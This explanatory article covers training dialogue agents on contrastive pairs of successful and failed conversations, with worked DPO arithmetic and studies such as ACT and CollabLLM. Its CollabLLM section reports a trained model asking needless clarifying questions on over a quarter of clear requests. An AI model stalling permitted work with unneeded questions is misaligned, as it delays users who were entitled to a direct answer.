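# Training dialogue agents on pairs of successful and unsuccessful conversations

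## Dialogue agents and the ways they learn from conversations

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with a person to get something done, such as answering a question about a company's accounts or changing a flight booking. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. This training makes the model's replies fluent, but it is not enough to teach the model good judgement about when to ask a question and when to act. Developers therefore train the model further on conversations. The model itself held many of these conversations, and a good share of them fail.

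Contrastive training uses failed conversations as well as successful ones. Each contrastive pair contains a success and a failure, which can be two conversations on the same task or two continuations of one conversation. Training shifts the model's probabilities toward the success and away from the failure. How much the model learns, and whether it learns the right thing, depends on which conversations are paired, the formula that compares them, and who decided which one succeeded.

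### How a language model conducts a conversation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software samples one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore gives every possible reply a probability, given the conversation so far. A rule that does this is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs can learn to act from the results of their actions. Training changes the policy by changing the numerical weights inside the model.

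A *turn* is one contribution to the conversation. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building tests for dialogue agents, describes two ways the agent can take its turn. It can send the user a message, after which the user speaks, or it can make a tool call, which is a structured request to another program, such as a database of orders. The program may change a record before it returns a result that only the agent sees, and the agent then continues. A *dialogue path*, also called a trajectory, a session or a rollout, is the full sequence of turns from the opening to the outcome, including tool calls and their results. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) writes a path as o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on, where each a is an action by the agent and each o is an observation, either a user's message or a tool's result. The policy chooses a₃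 from everything up to and including o₃.

The agent controls only its actions (the a's), but the observations it receives (the o's) depend on them. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), separates tests that supply a fixed transcript from interactive tasks, in which the model's reply changes what it will learn later. For instance, a clarifying question may lead the user to state a condition they had left out. Such a question contains no answer, but for some requests it is the best reply, so nobody can judge a reply by its text alone.

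An *outcome verdict* is the judgement, made at the end of the path, that the path succeeded or failed. A program, another model, a simulated user or a person can make it. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, uses a program. In one of its retail tasks, the agent succeeds only if its sole change to the database was to return the right items from the right order to the right payment method, and if its messages to the user contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent can reach that end state by any route. Keren and colleagues point out that a single check on the final state overlooks how efficient the conversation was and how well the agent treated the user.

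A *reward* is the verdict on a conversation, expressed as a number for use in training. In the simplest case, it is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the average reward over many conversations is the success rate, which training is meant to raise.

### The liabilities question

A user asks for a company's total liabilities without naming a year. The agent has a table that lists 1,305 dollars for 2018 and 909 dollars for 2019. What should the agent reply?

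The table belongs to *PACIFIC*, a collection of conversations about financial tables and texts that Deng, Lei and colleagues (2022) assembled partly to study when an agent should ask for clarification. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the case as an illustration. A model trained only on example replies gave the wrong answer, 909 dollars. A second model, trained with the paper's contrastive method, asked which year the user meant. A simulated user replied 2018, and the model gave the correct answer, 1,305 dollars.

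Language models often make the mistake of guessing when a request is ambiguous. Chen and colleagues name overhedging as another common fault, where the agent's answer is so cautious that it is of little use to the user. The table below gives a starting probability and a chance of success for each of the three replies to consider. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| First reply | Probability before training | Chance of success after this reply | Contribution to the success rate |
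|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which year | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Guess the latest year (909 dollars) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Answer vaguely | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The numbers are based on three assumptions: half of all users mean 2019, one vague answer in ten leads to success, and an agent that asks still fails one time in ten, because the user gives up or the agent then reads the wrong column. The contributions add up to a success rate of 0.50, compared with 0.90 for an agent that always asks.

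Suppose the agent holds 100 of these conversations and the results match the expected proportions exactly. Fifty succeed, of which 30 began with a guess, 18 with the question and 2 with a vague answer. Fifty fail, of which 30 began with a guess, 18 with a vague answer and 2 with the question. The guess is as common among the failures as among the successes, and even the question, the best of the three replies, appears in two failures. The outcome of a single conversation is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its opening reply. The useful information is in how often each reply leads to success or failure, and training methods differ in how much of it they use.

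### What each method does with the failures

*Success-only training* discards the fifty failures and applies supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the fifty successes. SFT raises the probability of given example replies and uses no negative examples. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, lists several names for the same idea, including rejection sampling, and derives the probabilities it aims for. With enough data and a perfect fit, the new probability of a reply is its old probability times its chance of success, divided by the overall success rate. For the liabilities question, that gives 0.36 for asking, 0.60 for guessing and 0.04 for answering vaguely, and the success rate rises from 0.50 to about 0.63. The probability of guessing stays the same because its chance of success equals the average.

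Russo proves that this exact form of the method cannot lower the success rate. When it brings little improvement, it has hardly changed the policy. A second round on fresh conversations would improve the liabilities agent further, to about 0.70. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) prove that repeating the procedure converges to an optimal policy on a broad class of decision problems.

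*Supervised correction* keeps the failed conversation up to the turn where it went wrong and puts a better reply there. For the liabilities question, the training example would be the user's request followed by "Which year are you asking about?" in place of "909 dollars". This is again SFT, so the wrong reply becomes less probable only indirectly, as the correct one takes up more of the total. Somebody also has to know what the better reply is. In the experiments of Zeng and colleagues, a language model in the role of expert goes through conversations that the agent itself held, marks each turn as correct or incorrect and writes a corrected action for every incorrect one. It does this with the reference solution and the grading criteria at hand, neither of which the agent ever sees. (Their own proposal goes further and also trains the agent on a written critique of each mistake.)

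Model builders use corrections in more than one form. The technical report for the language model *Motif 3* (2026) describes a preliminary model that locates failure-prone decisions in unsuccessful paths. The developers then generate related cases and obtain corrected actions for them. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), an expert model takes over from the agent partway through a programming task. The agent is trained only on the expert's part, and only if the finished code passes all its tests, so paths that fail even after the takeover are still discarded.

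*Contrastive training* uses the failed reply itself, making it less probable relative to a better one. A pair for the liabilities question might have the clarifying question as the better reply and "909 dollars" as the worse. Nobody has to write an ideal answer, as long as one conversation on the task went better than another. The most common formula is direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the better and the worse reply, each measured relative to a *reference model*, which is a frozen copy of the model from before contrastive training. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a project on training models to use software tools, takes this approach after supervised training, with a frozen copy of the supervised model as the reference. Each of its pairs consists of two single decisions, and the conversation that followed each decision is used only to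 determine which was better.

*Reinforcement learning* has the model hold new conversations, scores them, and adjusts the policy to make replies from high-scoring conversations more probable. Many versions compare each conversation's reward with an average, often taken over a group of conversations on the same task, so the low reward of a failed conversation makes its replies less probable. Over the hundred liabilities conversations, the guess would become more probable thirty times and less probable thirty times, and these changes would roughly cancel. The clarifying question would become more probable eighteen times and less probable twice. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains agents this way against a simulated user, another language model that plays the customer.

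Reinforcement learning needs *on-policy* data, meaning conversations that the current model or a recent version of it produced. The other methods can also learn from conversations that people or other models held, and such data are often cheaper. But another model may make mistakes that this model almost never would, and lowering the probability of a reply that is already very unlikely changes little.

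Training usually acts only on the agent's own words, whatever the method. *MIMESIS* gives the model the user's messages and the tools' results as context but excludes them from the loss, since the agent did not choose them. The excluded share can be large. In the supervised stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, excluding system messages, user turns and tool results left 27 billion tokens, or 60.8 percent of the total, that counted toward the loss.

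Developers usually combine methods. Many train with a contrastive loss plus a term for successful conversations only. Sarangi and Sinha (2026) note in *Learning from Failures* that reports often find this combination works best, although there is little theory of when and why. Others use the methods in sequence. Verma (2026), in the handbook *What Broke & Why*, trains a web agent with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* follows SFT with six stages of reinforcement learning, three of them for agents that use tools. Training on human feedback comes last and targets qualities that no program can check.

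### Origins

Learning from failures predates language-model agents. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) applied it to robotics. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from demonstrations what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, and earlier methods had filtered out failed demonstrations as noise. The new method looked for behaviour that resembled the successes and differed from the failures. For a robot that had to move politely among people, the data were 47 paths driven by an expert and 59 driven badly on purpose in a simulator, for example by running into people or following them. The robot learned the expert's behaviour better from both sets than from the successes alone. Shiarlis and colleagues also described a difficulty that applies to dialogue agents. A failed path may be wrong throughout or in only one respect, and the label "failed"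 does not distinguish the two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced labels of success and failure with comparisons. People watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the agent on it. Feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions was enough for simulated robots and Atari games.

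Soon afterwards, in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) used negative examples to train a dialogue model that often contradicted what a speaker had just said. They kept the usual training on good replies and added a penalty of −log(1 − p) for each token of a contradictory reply, where p is the probability the model gives the token, so the penalty grows steeply as p approaches 1. Before the change, the model gave a neutral reply a higher probability than a contradictory one in only 18 percent of cases. Afterwards it did so in 78 percent, and it predicted ordinary dialogue only slightly less well. The model was tiny by present standards and called no tools, and the labels applied to single sentences regardless of how the conversation ended. The good and bad replies came from two separate collections, so they did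 not have to answer the same message.

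## How pairs of good and bad dialogues are built

A contrastive pair consists of a context x, a better continuation y⁺ and a worse continuation y⁻. The context is everything the two sides share, which always includes the user's opening request and may include many turns of conversation. Each continuation can be a single reply or the whole rest of the dialogue. A verdict ranks y⁺ above y⁻ because y⁺ served the user's task better, and one training step uses both. For the liabilities question, x is the table and the user's request.

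Supervised correction would use the same x and y⁺ but leave out y⁻. It also requires y⁺ to be right, because the model will imitate it, while training on pairs only requires y⁺ to be better than y⁻.

A preference between two styles has the same form as a contrastive pair. An annotator who prefers a warm tone to a curt one also produces a context x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, and a contrastive loss can be computed on them in the same way. But if both replies lead the user to the right figure, the ranking contains no information about success. Whether a pair reflects success depends on how the developer chose the two replies and what the verdict measured, and the data format doesn't show either.

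There are five common constructions, and some methods combine them.

| Construction | What both sides share | What decides the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Two whole dialogues | The opening request | How each dialogue ended |
| Two continuations from a branching point | The history up to one turn | How each continuation ended |
| Scripted failure | The opening request or a longer history | The script, which fixes the mistake in advance |
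| Strong model against weak model | The history | Which model wrote the reply |
| Ranking by simulated continuations | The history | The average score of several possible futures |

The more opening turns a good and a bad dialogue share, the fewer possible explanations there are for their different outcomes. But pairs that share many turns are harder to get, because software has to return to a chosen turn and continue the conversation differently from there. This is easy to do with a simulated user, but it can't be done with a customer who has already left.

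### Two whole dialogues from the same start

The simplest way to build a pair is to let an agent attempt a task several times and match a good attempt with a bad one. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2026) uses this method to train a model to find out what a person wants before it answers, for example whether someone who asks for a pasta recipe is a vegetarian. For every combination of task and persona, the model holds ten conversations with a simulated user who knows the persona. Another model, which also knows the persona, writes an ideal answer. A frozen copy of the untrained model then computes how probable that answer is after each conversation. The conversation that gives the answer the highest probability becomes the good dialogue in the pair, and the one that gives it the lowest becomes the bad dialogue.

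The two conversations in a pair can diverge at the first question, after which the user's answers differ too. The unsuccessful conversation may still contain several good questions, and training discourages those along with the rest. With Mistral 7B as the agent, plain DPO on these pairs did worse than SFT on the best conversations alone. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's final answers to the untrained model's in 61.3 percent of comparisons, against 73.8 percent for the SFT model. Dou and Liu attribute DPO's weaker result to noise in the automatically generated conversations. SFT followed by DPO, with extra weight on the final answer, reached 83.2 percent.

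The invented numbers for the liabilities question show another weakness. Suppose a developer pairs successes with failures at random. The guess opens 60 percent of the dialogues in each group, so both dialogues open with it in 36 percent of the pairs. Including the few pairs where both open with the question or both with a vague answer, the two dialogues open the same way in 39 percent of the pairs. The agent may learn something about later turns from those pairs, but they don't compare asking with guessing. SDPO, a method for social agents, compares only selected segments of the two dialogues.

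### Two continuations from one branching point

A *branching point* is the turn at which two dialogue paths with the same history first differ. A developer can create one on purpose by replaying a conversation up to some turn and changing what the agent does there. *Ask Only When Needed* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that can consult a store of past experience. Whenever the agent looks something up, software restores the same history, blocks the lookup and lets the agent continue without it. The lookup earns a bonus if its branch went better, judged by reward and number of steps, and a penalty if it went worse. These agents act in text simulations and do not serve customers. The paper uses the comparison in a reward for reinforcement learning, but the same method would also work for building DPO pairs.

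Branching ensures that every comparison concerns the chosen decision, but luck can still affect which conversation succeeds. If the liabilities agent continues once from the question and once from the guess, only the question succeeds in 45 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.5), and only the guess succeeds in 5 percent (0.1 × 0.5). In the other half, both succeed or both fail, so there is no winner. One in ten usable pairs therefore has the wrong label, even though the two conversations share the same history and every verdict is correct.

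A developer working only from finished conversations must find the branching points afterwards. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) does this for tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench with 375 customer-service tasks in airline, retail, telecom and banking. The agent is Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. For each failed path, the procedure looks for a successful path on the same task and tries two ways of aligning them.

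The procedure first describes the agent's situation at the failed decision by a few features, such as the booking in question, the goal still to reach and the facts known so far. It then searches the successful path for a turn with the same booking and goal and at least 40 percent overlap in the known facts. If the agent acted differently there, the two actions form a pair. This produces more pairs, but the two histories are only similar, and the training example puts the failed action after the successful path's history, where the agent never took it. If no turn matches, the procedure compares the two paths message by message, using the speaker's role and the first 50 characters, until they diverge.

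A successful and a failed conversation may first differ in something harmless, such as the order in which the agent looks up two records, with the mistake coming six turns later. Tang therefore filters the pairs using the benchmark's notes on which actions are correct. The filter discards a pair if the successful path already contained an error before the branching point, or if the notes mark the action from the failed path as correct. Without such notes, many of the retail pairs would have penalised a correct action or rewarded a path that had already gone wrong. The filter removed 57 percent of the candidate pairs in retail, 26 percent in airline, 14 percent in telecom and 12 percent in banking, leaving 161 pairs in total.

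Tang combined training on these pairs with a *tool graph*, a map of which tools are useful to call after which others, with weights estimated from 532 successful paths. The graph provides advice for the agent's instructions and helps choose among candidate tool calls. The average reward was 0.304 for the plain agent, 0.338 with the graph, and 0.355 with both the graph and DPO. The 0.017 gain from adding DPO is equivalent to about six tasks out of 375.

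DPO helped most in airline (0.667 to 0.713) and retail (0.289 to 0.319). In telecom, about half of the conversations used up their 50 steps on lookups before the agent changed anything, and training on pairs of diverging actions did not directly teach it when to stop looking. The context in the training pairs also has to match the context in deployment. An earlier version left the graph's advice out of training but included it in deployment, and the average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296.

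This is modest evidence for building pairs this way. The pairs came from the same tasks used for testing, and Tang chose the final settings from 16 options after trying them on those tasks. The plain agent was run only once, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Scripted failures

If the developer knows in advance which mistakes matter, a program can write them. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DiaTool-DPO*, describe a tool-using dialogue as a movement through five states:

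1. The conversation has just begun.
2. The agent knows which tool to use but lacks some of the details the tool requires.
3. The agent knows the tool and has all the details.
4. The agent has called the tool and is waiting for the result.
5. The result has arrived, and the agent only has to report it.

The right route depends on the request. If the user supplies everything at once, the agent should go 1→3→4→5. If details are missing, it should pass through state 2 as many times as it needs to collect them. If no available tool can do the job, it should decline and stay in state 1. Jung and colleagues started with complete requests from a public collection of tool-use dialogues. To create incomplete requests, they had GPT-4 Turbo remove details from each one and write the exchange in which the user supplies them. To create requests that the agent should decline, they deleted the necessary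 tool from its list. The program then paired each request with its own route as the winner and a route suited to a different kind of request as the loser, which produced 16,794 pairs.

| Request | Winner | Loser | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Calls the tool at once | Asks for details it already has | 5,181 |
| Complete | Calls the tool at once | Declines | 2,652 |
| Details missing | Asks for all of them, then calls | Invents some or all of them | 5,181 |
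| Details missing | Asks for all of them, then calls | Declines | 2,651 |
| No suitable tool | Declines | Calls a tool anyway | 1,129 |

Because a script builds the pairs, nobody has to hold or judge a conversation, and the labels are correct by construction. But the two dialogues in a pair share only the opening request and the list of tools, and they also tend to differ in length. When details are missing, the good dialogue averages 4.11 turns and the bad one 2.80. When no tool fits, the good dialogue takes one turn and the bad one averages 2.33. A model could therefore learn to favor a certain length instead of learning the intended lesson. The design reduces this risk because asking more questions is right in one group of pairs and wrong in another. Jung and colleagues also adjust the training loss for the number of turns.

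The main test, in Korean, used Llama 3 8B after supervised training on tool use. The share of cases in which the model properly asked for missing details rose from 0.639 to 0.917, and the share in which it properly declined rose from 0.826 to 0.913. The share of correct tool calls changed little, from 0.843 to 0.857. The abstract reports the first two changes as improvements of 44 and 9.6 percent, which are relative gains.

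Further SFT on the winners alone raised the score for asking to 0.806 and the score for declining to that of the contrastive model, but it lowered the score for correct tool calls to 0.457. The model learned from the same good dialogues to ask and decline, but not when to avoid doing so. The size of these effects is uncertain because every figure comes from a single run and the test for declining may be small. All its reported scores are multiples of 1/23, which suggests 23 cases. If so, the gain in declining is two more correct refusals. With another 8-billion-parameter model, the score for declining fell from 0.913 to 0.826.

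### Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training

The model in training might never make a mistake that was scripted or taken from another source. Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), the 2024 method behind the liabilities example, starts from scripted pairs and replaces one side of each with the model's own behaviour. Chen and colleagues apply it to tasks where the model can either ask a clarifying question or answer.

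The pairs are built from a set of good conversations. At each of the agent's turns, the reply in the data becomes the winner of a pair. If that reply asks a clarifying question, the *rejected action* is to answer, and if it answers, the rejected action is to ask a clarifying question. Google's model Gemini Ultra receives the conversation so far with an instruction to carry out the rejected action, and its reply becomes the loser.

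Before each training update, the model writes its own reply to the same history, called the on-policy sample. A second language model classifies this reply as a question or an answer, and one of three things follows.

- The action is wrong, for example because the model states a figure where it should have asked. The model's reply replaces the scripted loser.
- The action is right, but the conversation ends badly. To find this out, a simulated user, who has a summary of what the real user wanted, replies to any question the model asks, and the model continues until it gives an answer. If the answer is too far from the correct one, the whole simulated path becomes the loser.
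- The action is right and the final answer is acceptable. The whole simulated path becomes the winner.

The pair then goes into the ordinary DPO loss, and the process repeats with the updated model. Chen and colleagues call this "quasi-online" because only one side of each pair comes from the current model. Sampling both sides from that model would not guarantee a contrast, because it may well choose the same action both times given the same history.

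In the second case, if the model asks a sensible clarifying question but then reads the wrong column, its whole conversation becomes the losing example, even though the question was right. The winning example is still the clarifying question from the data. Both examples ask for clarification, so the useful contrast is in the final answer, but the loss also penalizes the model's own wording of the question.

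The experiments used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that was small even when the work appeared, so the comparison between constructions is more informative than the absolute scores. The table shows results on PACIFIC after training on 50 conversations. Macro F1 measures how well the model chose between asking and answering. It averages the scores for the two actions, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the more common one. The last column gives the score for the final answer in conversations where the model first asked a question.

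| Training method | Choice of action (macro F1) | Answer after a question (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| DPO, strong model against weak model | 59.4 | 35.6 |
| ACT with random actions | 63.2 | 32.8 |
| ACT without on-policy samples | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| ACT with samples but no simulation | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

In the strong-against-weak method, Gemini Ultra wrote every winning reply and the smaller Gemini Pro wrote every losing one. Developers often use this method when they have no human judgements, because nobody has to judge each reply. But both models may ask a clarifying question, or both may answer, and sometimes the weaker model makes the better choice. In those cases, the labels show which model wrote each reply but don't reliably show which decision was better. Training on these pairs gave worse results than SFT with 50 conversations. With 250, it scored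 87.7, compared with 86.9 for SFT and 89.6 for ACT, so the method can work when there is more data.

Variants of ACT show what each of its parts contributes. When the actions on both sides of each pair were random, the score fell below that of SFT, so the gain depends on pairing the right action with the wrong one. Fixed scripted pairs improved the choice of action, but the answers after a question were slightly worse than with SFT. On-policy samples produced the largest further gain in the choice of action. Simulating the rest of the conversation added less than one point to the choice of action and seven points to the later answers, as expected, since only a simulated path contains a later answer.

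The published version's other comparisons are mixed. Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, another form of DPO that samples from the current model, scored 67.7 for choosing the action, also below SFT. When Gemini rather than people labelled the actions, ACT still reached 80.1. On Abg-CoQA, a set of ambiguous questions about short texts, SFT on 100 conversations chose between asking and answering slightly better than ACT (52.6 against 51.1), although ACT's final answers were closer to the correct ones. In writing database queries, ACT doubled the share of correct results with 50 conversations, from 21.9 to 43.6 percent. With 250, the difference was only 52.3 against 51.0, and SFT on all 14,000 conversations reached 63.1. ACT therefore helps mainly when there is little training data. The method also assumes that each request is objectively either ambiguous or clear, and Chen and colleagues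 warn that noisy labels can teach a model to ask unnecessary questions.

### Replies ranked by simulated futures

ACT requires a label for the right action at each turn. Simulation can also replace that label. The developer samples several replies to one history, lets each conversation run on with a simulated user, and ranks the replies by how those conversations turn out. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply m, given the history h and the user's goal g, as

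score(m | h, g) = average of R(h, m, future | g) over simulated futures.

R scores the whole conversation by adding a measure of task success to a language model's rating of how engaging the exchange was, then subtracting a length penalty of at most 1. At each turn, the ranking gives a better and a worse reply for DPO. In the liabilities example, with success as the only criterion, averaging over many simulated futures would score the clarifying question near 0.9 and the guess near 0.5. Averaging reduces the chance errors that mislabel one pair in ten when each reply has a single continuation. To limit computation, Wu and colleagues simulate only a few turns ahead and find that two turns give a good balance.

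In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words but leaves several choices open. One reply supplies code that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user had not requested. The other asks about the user's preferences. A language model that rated only the immediate reply for helpfulness scored the code higher. A check on task success gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored clearly higher only when the replies were judged by simulating the rest of the conversation.

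Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on document editing, programming and mathematics, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. Before training, the model solved 11.0 percent of the mathematics problems, or 12.5 percent when instructed to ask questions. It solved 13.5 percent after SFT on the top-ranked replies, 15.5 percent after DPO on a fixed set of pairs, and 16.5 percent after further DPO on new pairs from the current model. The methods ranked in the same order on documents and code, with smaller differences.

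After training on programming, the model also asked for clarification more often on new material, including when it didn't need to. On Abg-CoQA, it asked for clarification on 52.8 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3 percent before training. But it answered only 72.3 percent of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4 percent, so it asked needlessly for more than a quarter of them.

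In an online study of the method, 201 people each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. Compared with the untrained model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time spent by 10.4 percent. Participants took longest with the third model, which was instructed to ask questions. One complained that it repeated the same questions, and a user of the trained model also objected to supplying information twice. The study supports the method as a whole, but it included no model trained by SFT on the same conversations, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from contrastive pairs and how much from better examples.

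When success, engagement and length are added into one number, a reply that is very good on one measure can win despite being poor on another. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a stricter rule. The paper's agent uses motivational interviewing, a style of coaching that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. A language-model judge gives each of the agent's replies three scores from 1 to 5, for drawing out reasons for change, responding well to reasons against it, and empathy.

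The conversation runs normally up to a branching point, where the coach produces three candidate replies. A simulated client answers each in three ways, and the branching continues for four steps, producing 81 paths. A reply's value on each dimension is its own score plus a discounted average of the values that follow it. Reply A beats reply B only if A is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. For example, if A has values (7, 6, 8) and B has (6, 6, 8), they form a pair. A third reply with values (9, 5, 8) forms no pair with A, because it is better on the first dimension and worse on the second. This rule avoids having to weigh empathy against persuasion, but it discards every comparison that involves a trade-off.

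Comparing candidates also yields no pairs when they all score alike, which happens once the coach has mastered an easy client. Long and colleagues therefore train the client too, using reversed pairs, so that it learns to say what the coach handles worst. They tested coaches against a difficult client from the eighth round of training. A coach that had practised with a fixed client levelled off at about 3.1 out of 5, while one that had practised with the changing client reached 4.25.

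The trained coach averaged 4.24 across four kinds of simulated client, compared with 2.77 after SFT alone and 3.99 for GPT-5.5 with the judge's scoring rules in its instructions. The same judge ranked the training pairs and scored this test, which favours the coach because it was trained on that judge's rankings. A motivational interviewing practitioner ranked a sample of pairs without seeing the scores and largely agreed with the judge, but no real clients took part.

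## How a loss learns from one good and one bad reply

A loss is a formula that turns the model's probabilities into a single number, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce that number. For a contrastive pair, the loss should fall when the better reply y⁺ gains probability relative to the worse reply y⁻. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method derived from Christiano and colleagues' approach of reinforcement learning on human preferences. DPO trains on the comparisons directly, without fitting a separate reward model.

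### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose every reply y has a reward r(x, y), a number that nobody observes. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which also underlies chess ratings, assumes that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when the two rewards are equal and 0.9 when the good reply's reward is 2.2 higher. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

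For human judges, the Bradley-Terry model is only an assumption. No set of rewards fits someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For pairs of successes and failures, the model can hold exactly. When the liabilities agent continues once from the clarifying question and once from the guess, the question leads to the success in nine of every ten usable pairs. The model gives the same figure if a reply's reward is the natural logarithm of its odds of success. The rewards are then log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the question, 0 for the guess and −2.20 for the vague answer.

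### The best policy near the reference model

A learned reward is accurate only for text similar to the text it was learned from. Reinforcement learning on preferences therefore maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the replies that π produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number β sets how much the divergence costs. The policy that maximises this objective is

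π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. It then divides by the normalising constant Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible replies, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. With the rewards above, the best policy for the liabilities question depends on β as follows.

| β | Ask which year | Guess | Answer vaguely | Success rate |
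|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.90 |

This calculation is easy with three replies, but a real language model can produce so many that computing Z(x) is impractical, which makes the formula hard to use directly.

### The loss

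Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term measures how far the best policy has moved the reply's log-probability from its old value. The second term, β log Z(x), depends on the context but not on the reply. Since y⁺ and y⁻ follow the same context, this term is the same in both rewards and cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. If the replies followed different contexts, their second terms would differ and would not cancel.

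The last step puts the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown best policy π\*. This gives the DPO loss for one pair:

m = β × [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))]

loss = −log σ(m)

The margin m is positive if training has increased the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. If we treat the model as a reward function, σ(m) is the probability it assigns to the preference recorded in the data. The loss is small when this probability is close to 1, and training minimises the average loss over all pairs. Computing the loss for each pair requires only four numbers, the log-probabilities of both replies under each of the two models.

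For the liabilities question, let y⁺ be the clarifying question, let y⁻ be the guess, and set β to 0.1, the usual value in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so m = 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Now suppose training moves both replies to a probability of 0.4 and leaves the vague answer at 0.2. Then:

- The question's log-ratio is log(0.4/0.2) = 0.693.
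- The guess's log-ratio is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.405.
- The margin is 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.405) = 0.110.
- σ(0.110) = 0.527, so the loss is −log 0.527 = 0.640.

The success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. The loss falls by less than a tenth because it multiplies every change in log-probability by β = 0.1 before applying σ.

How far would training go if it continued until the loss stopped falling? Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, answer this without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. If the winners and losers in the pairs are independent draws, the ideal policy multiplies each reply's old probability by

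(share among winners / share among losers)^(1/β)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the hundred liabilities conversations, the question opens 36 percent of the successes and 4 percent of the failures, a ratio of 9. The guess has a ratio of 1 and the vague answer a ratio of 1/9. These are the odds of success again, so the ideal policies are those in the table above. With β at 0.1, the question's ratio becomes 9 to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion. The step from 0.2 to 0.4 covers very little of that distance, so when training stops has a large effect on the result. If the question won every pair, there would be no end point at all, and the loss would keep falling as the gap widened.

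### The gradient

The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction in which to change the model's weights to increase the quantity fastest. Training takes small steps against the gradient of the loss. Since the derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), the gradient for one pair is

∇loss = −β × σ(−m) × [∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)]

A gradient descent step raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻. The factor σ(−m) weights the pair and equals 1 − σ(m), the probability the model gives to y⁻ being the better reply. A pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88, and one with a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.12, so the pairs the model ranks wrongly have the most influence. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that every pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of 1/2, so the weights differ only as training proceeds.

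Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising log π(y⁺) and lowering log π(y⁻) without this weight. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training could always reduce the loss by making the bad reply less probable, however improbable it already was. Asked to summarise forum posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over. A 6-billion-parameter model trained with the full loss wrote summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones in about 61 percent of comparisons, compared with 57 percent for a model trained by reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

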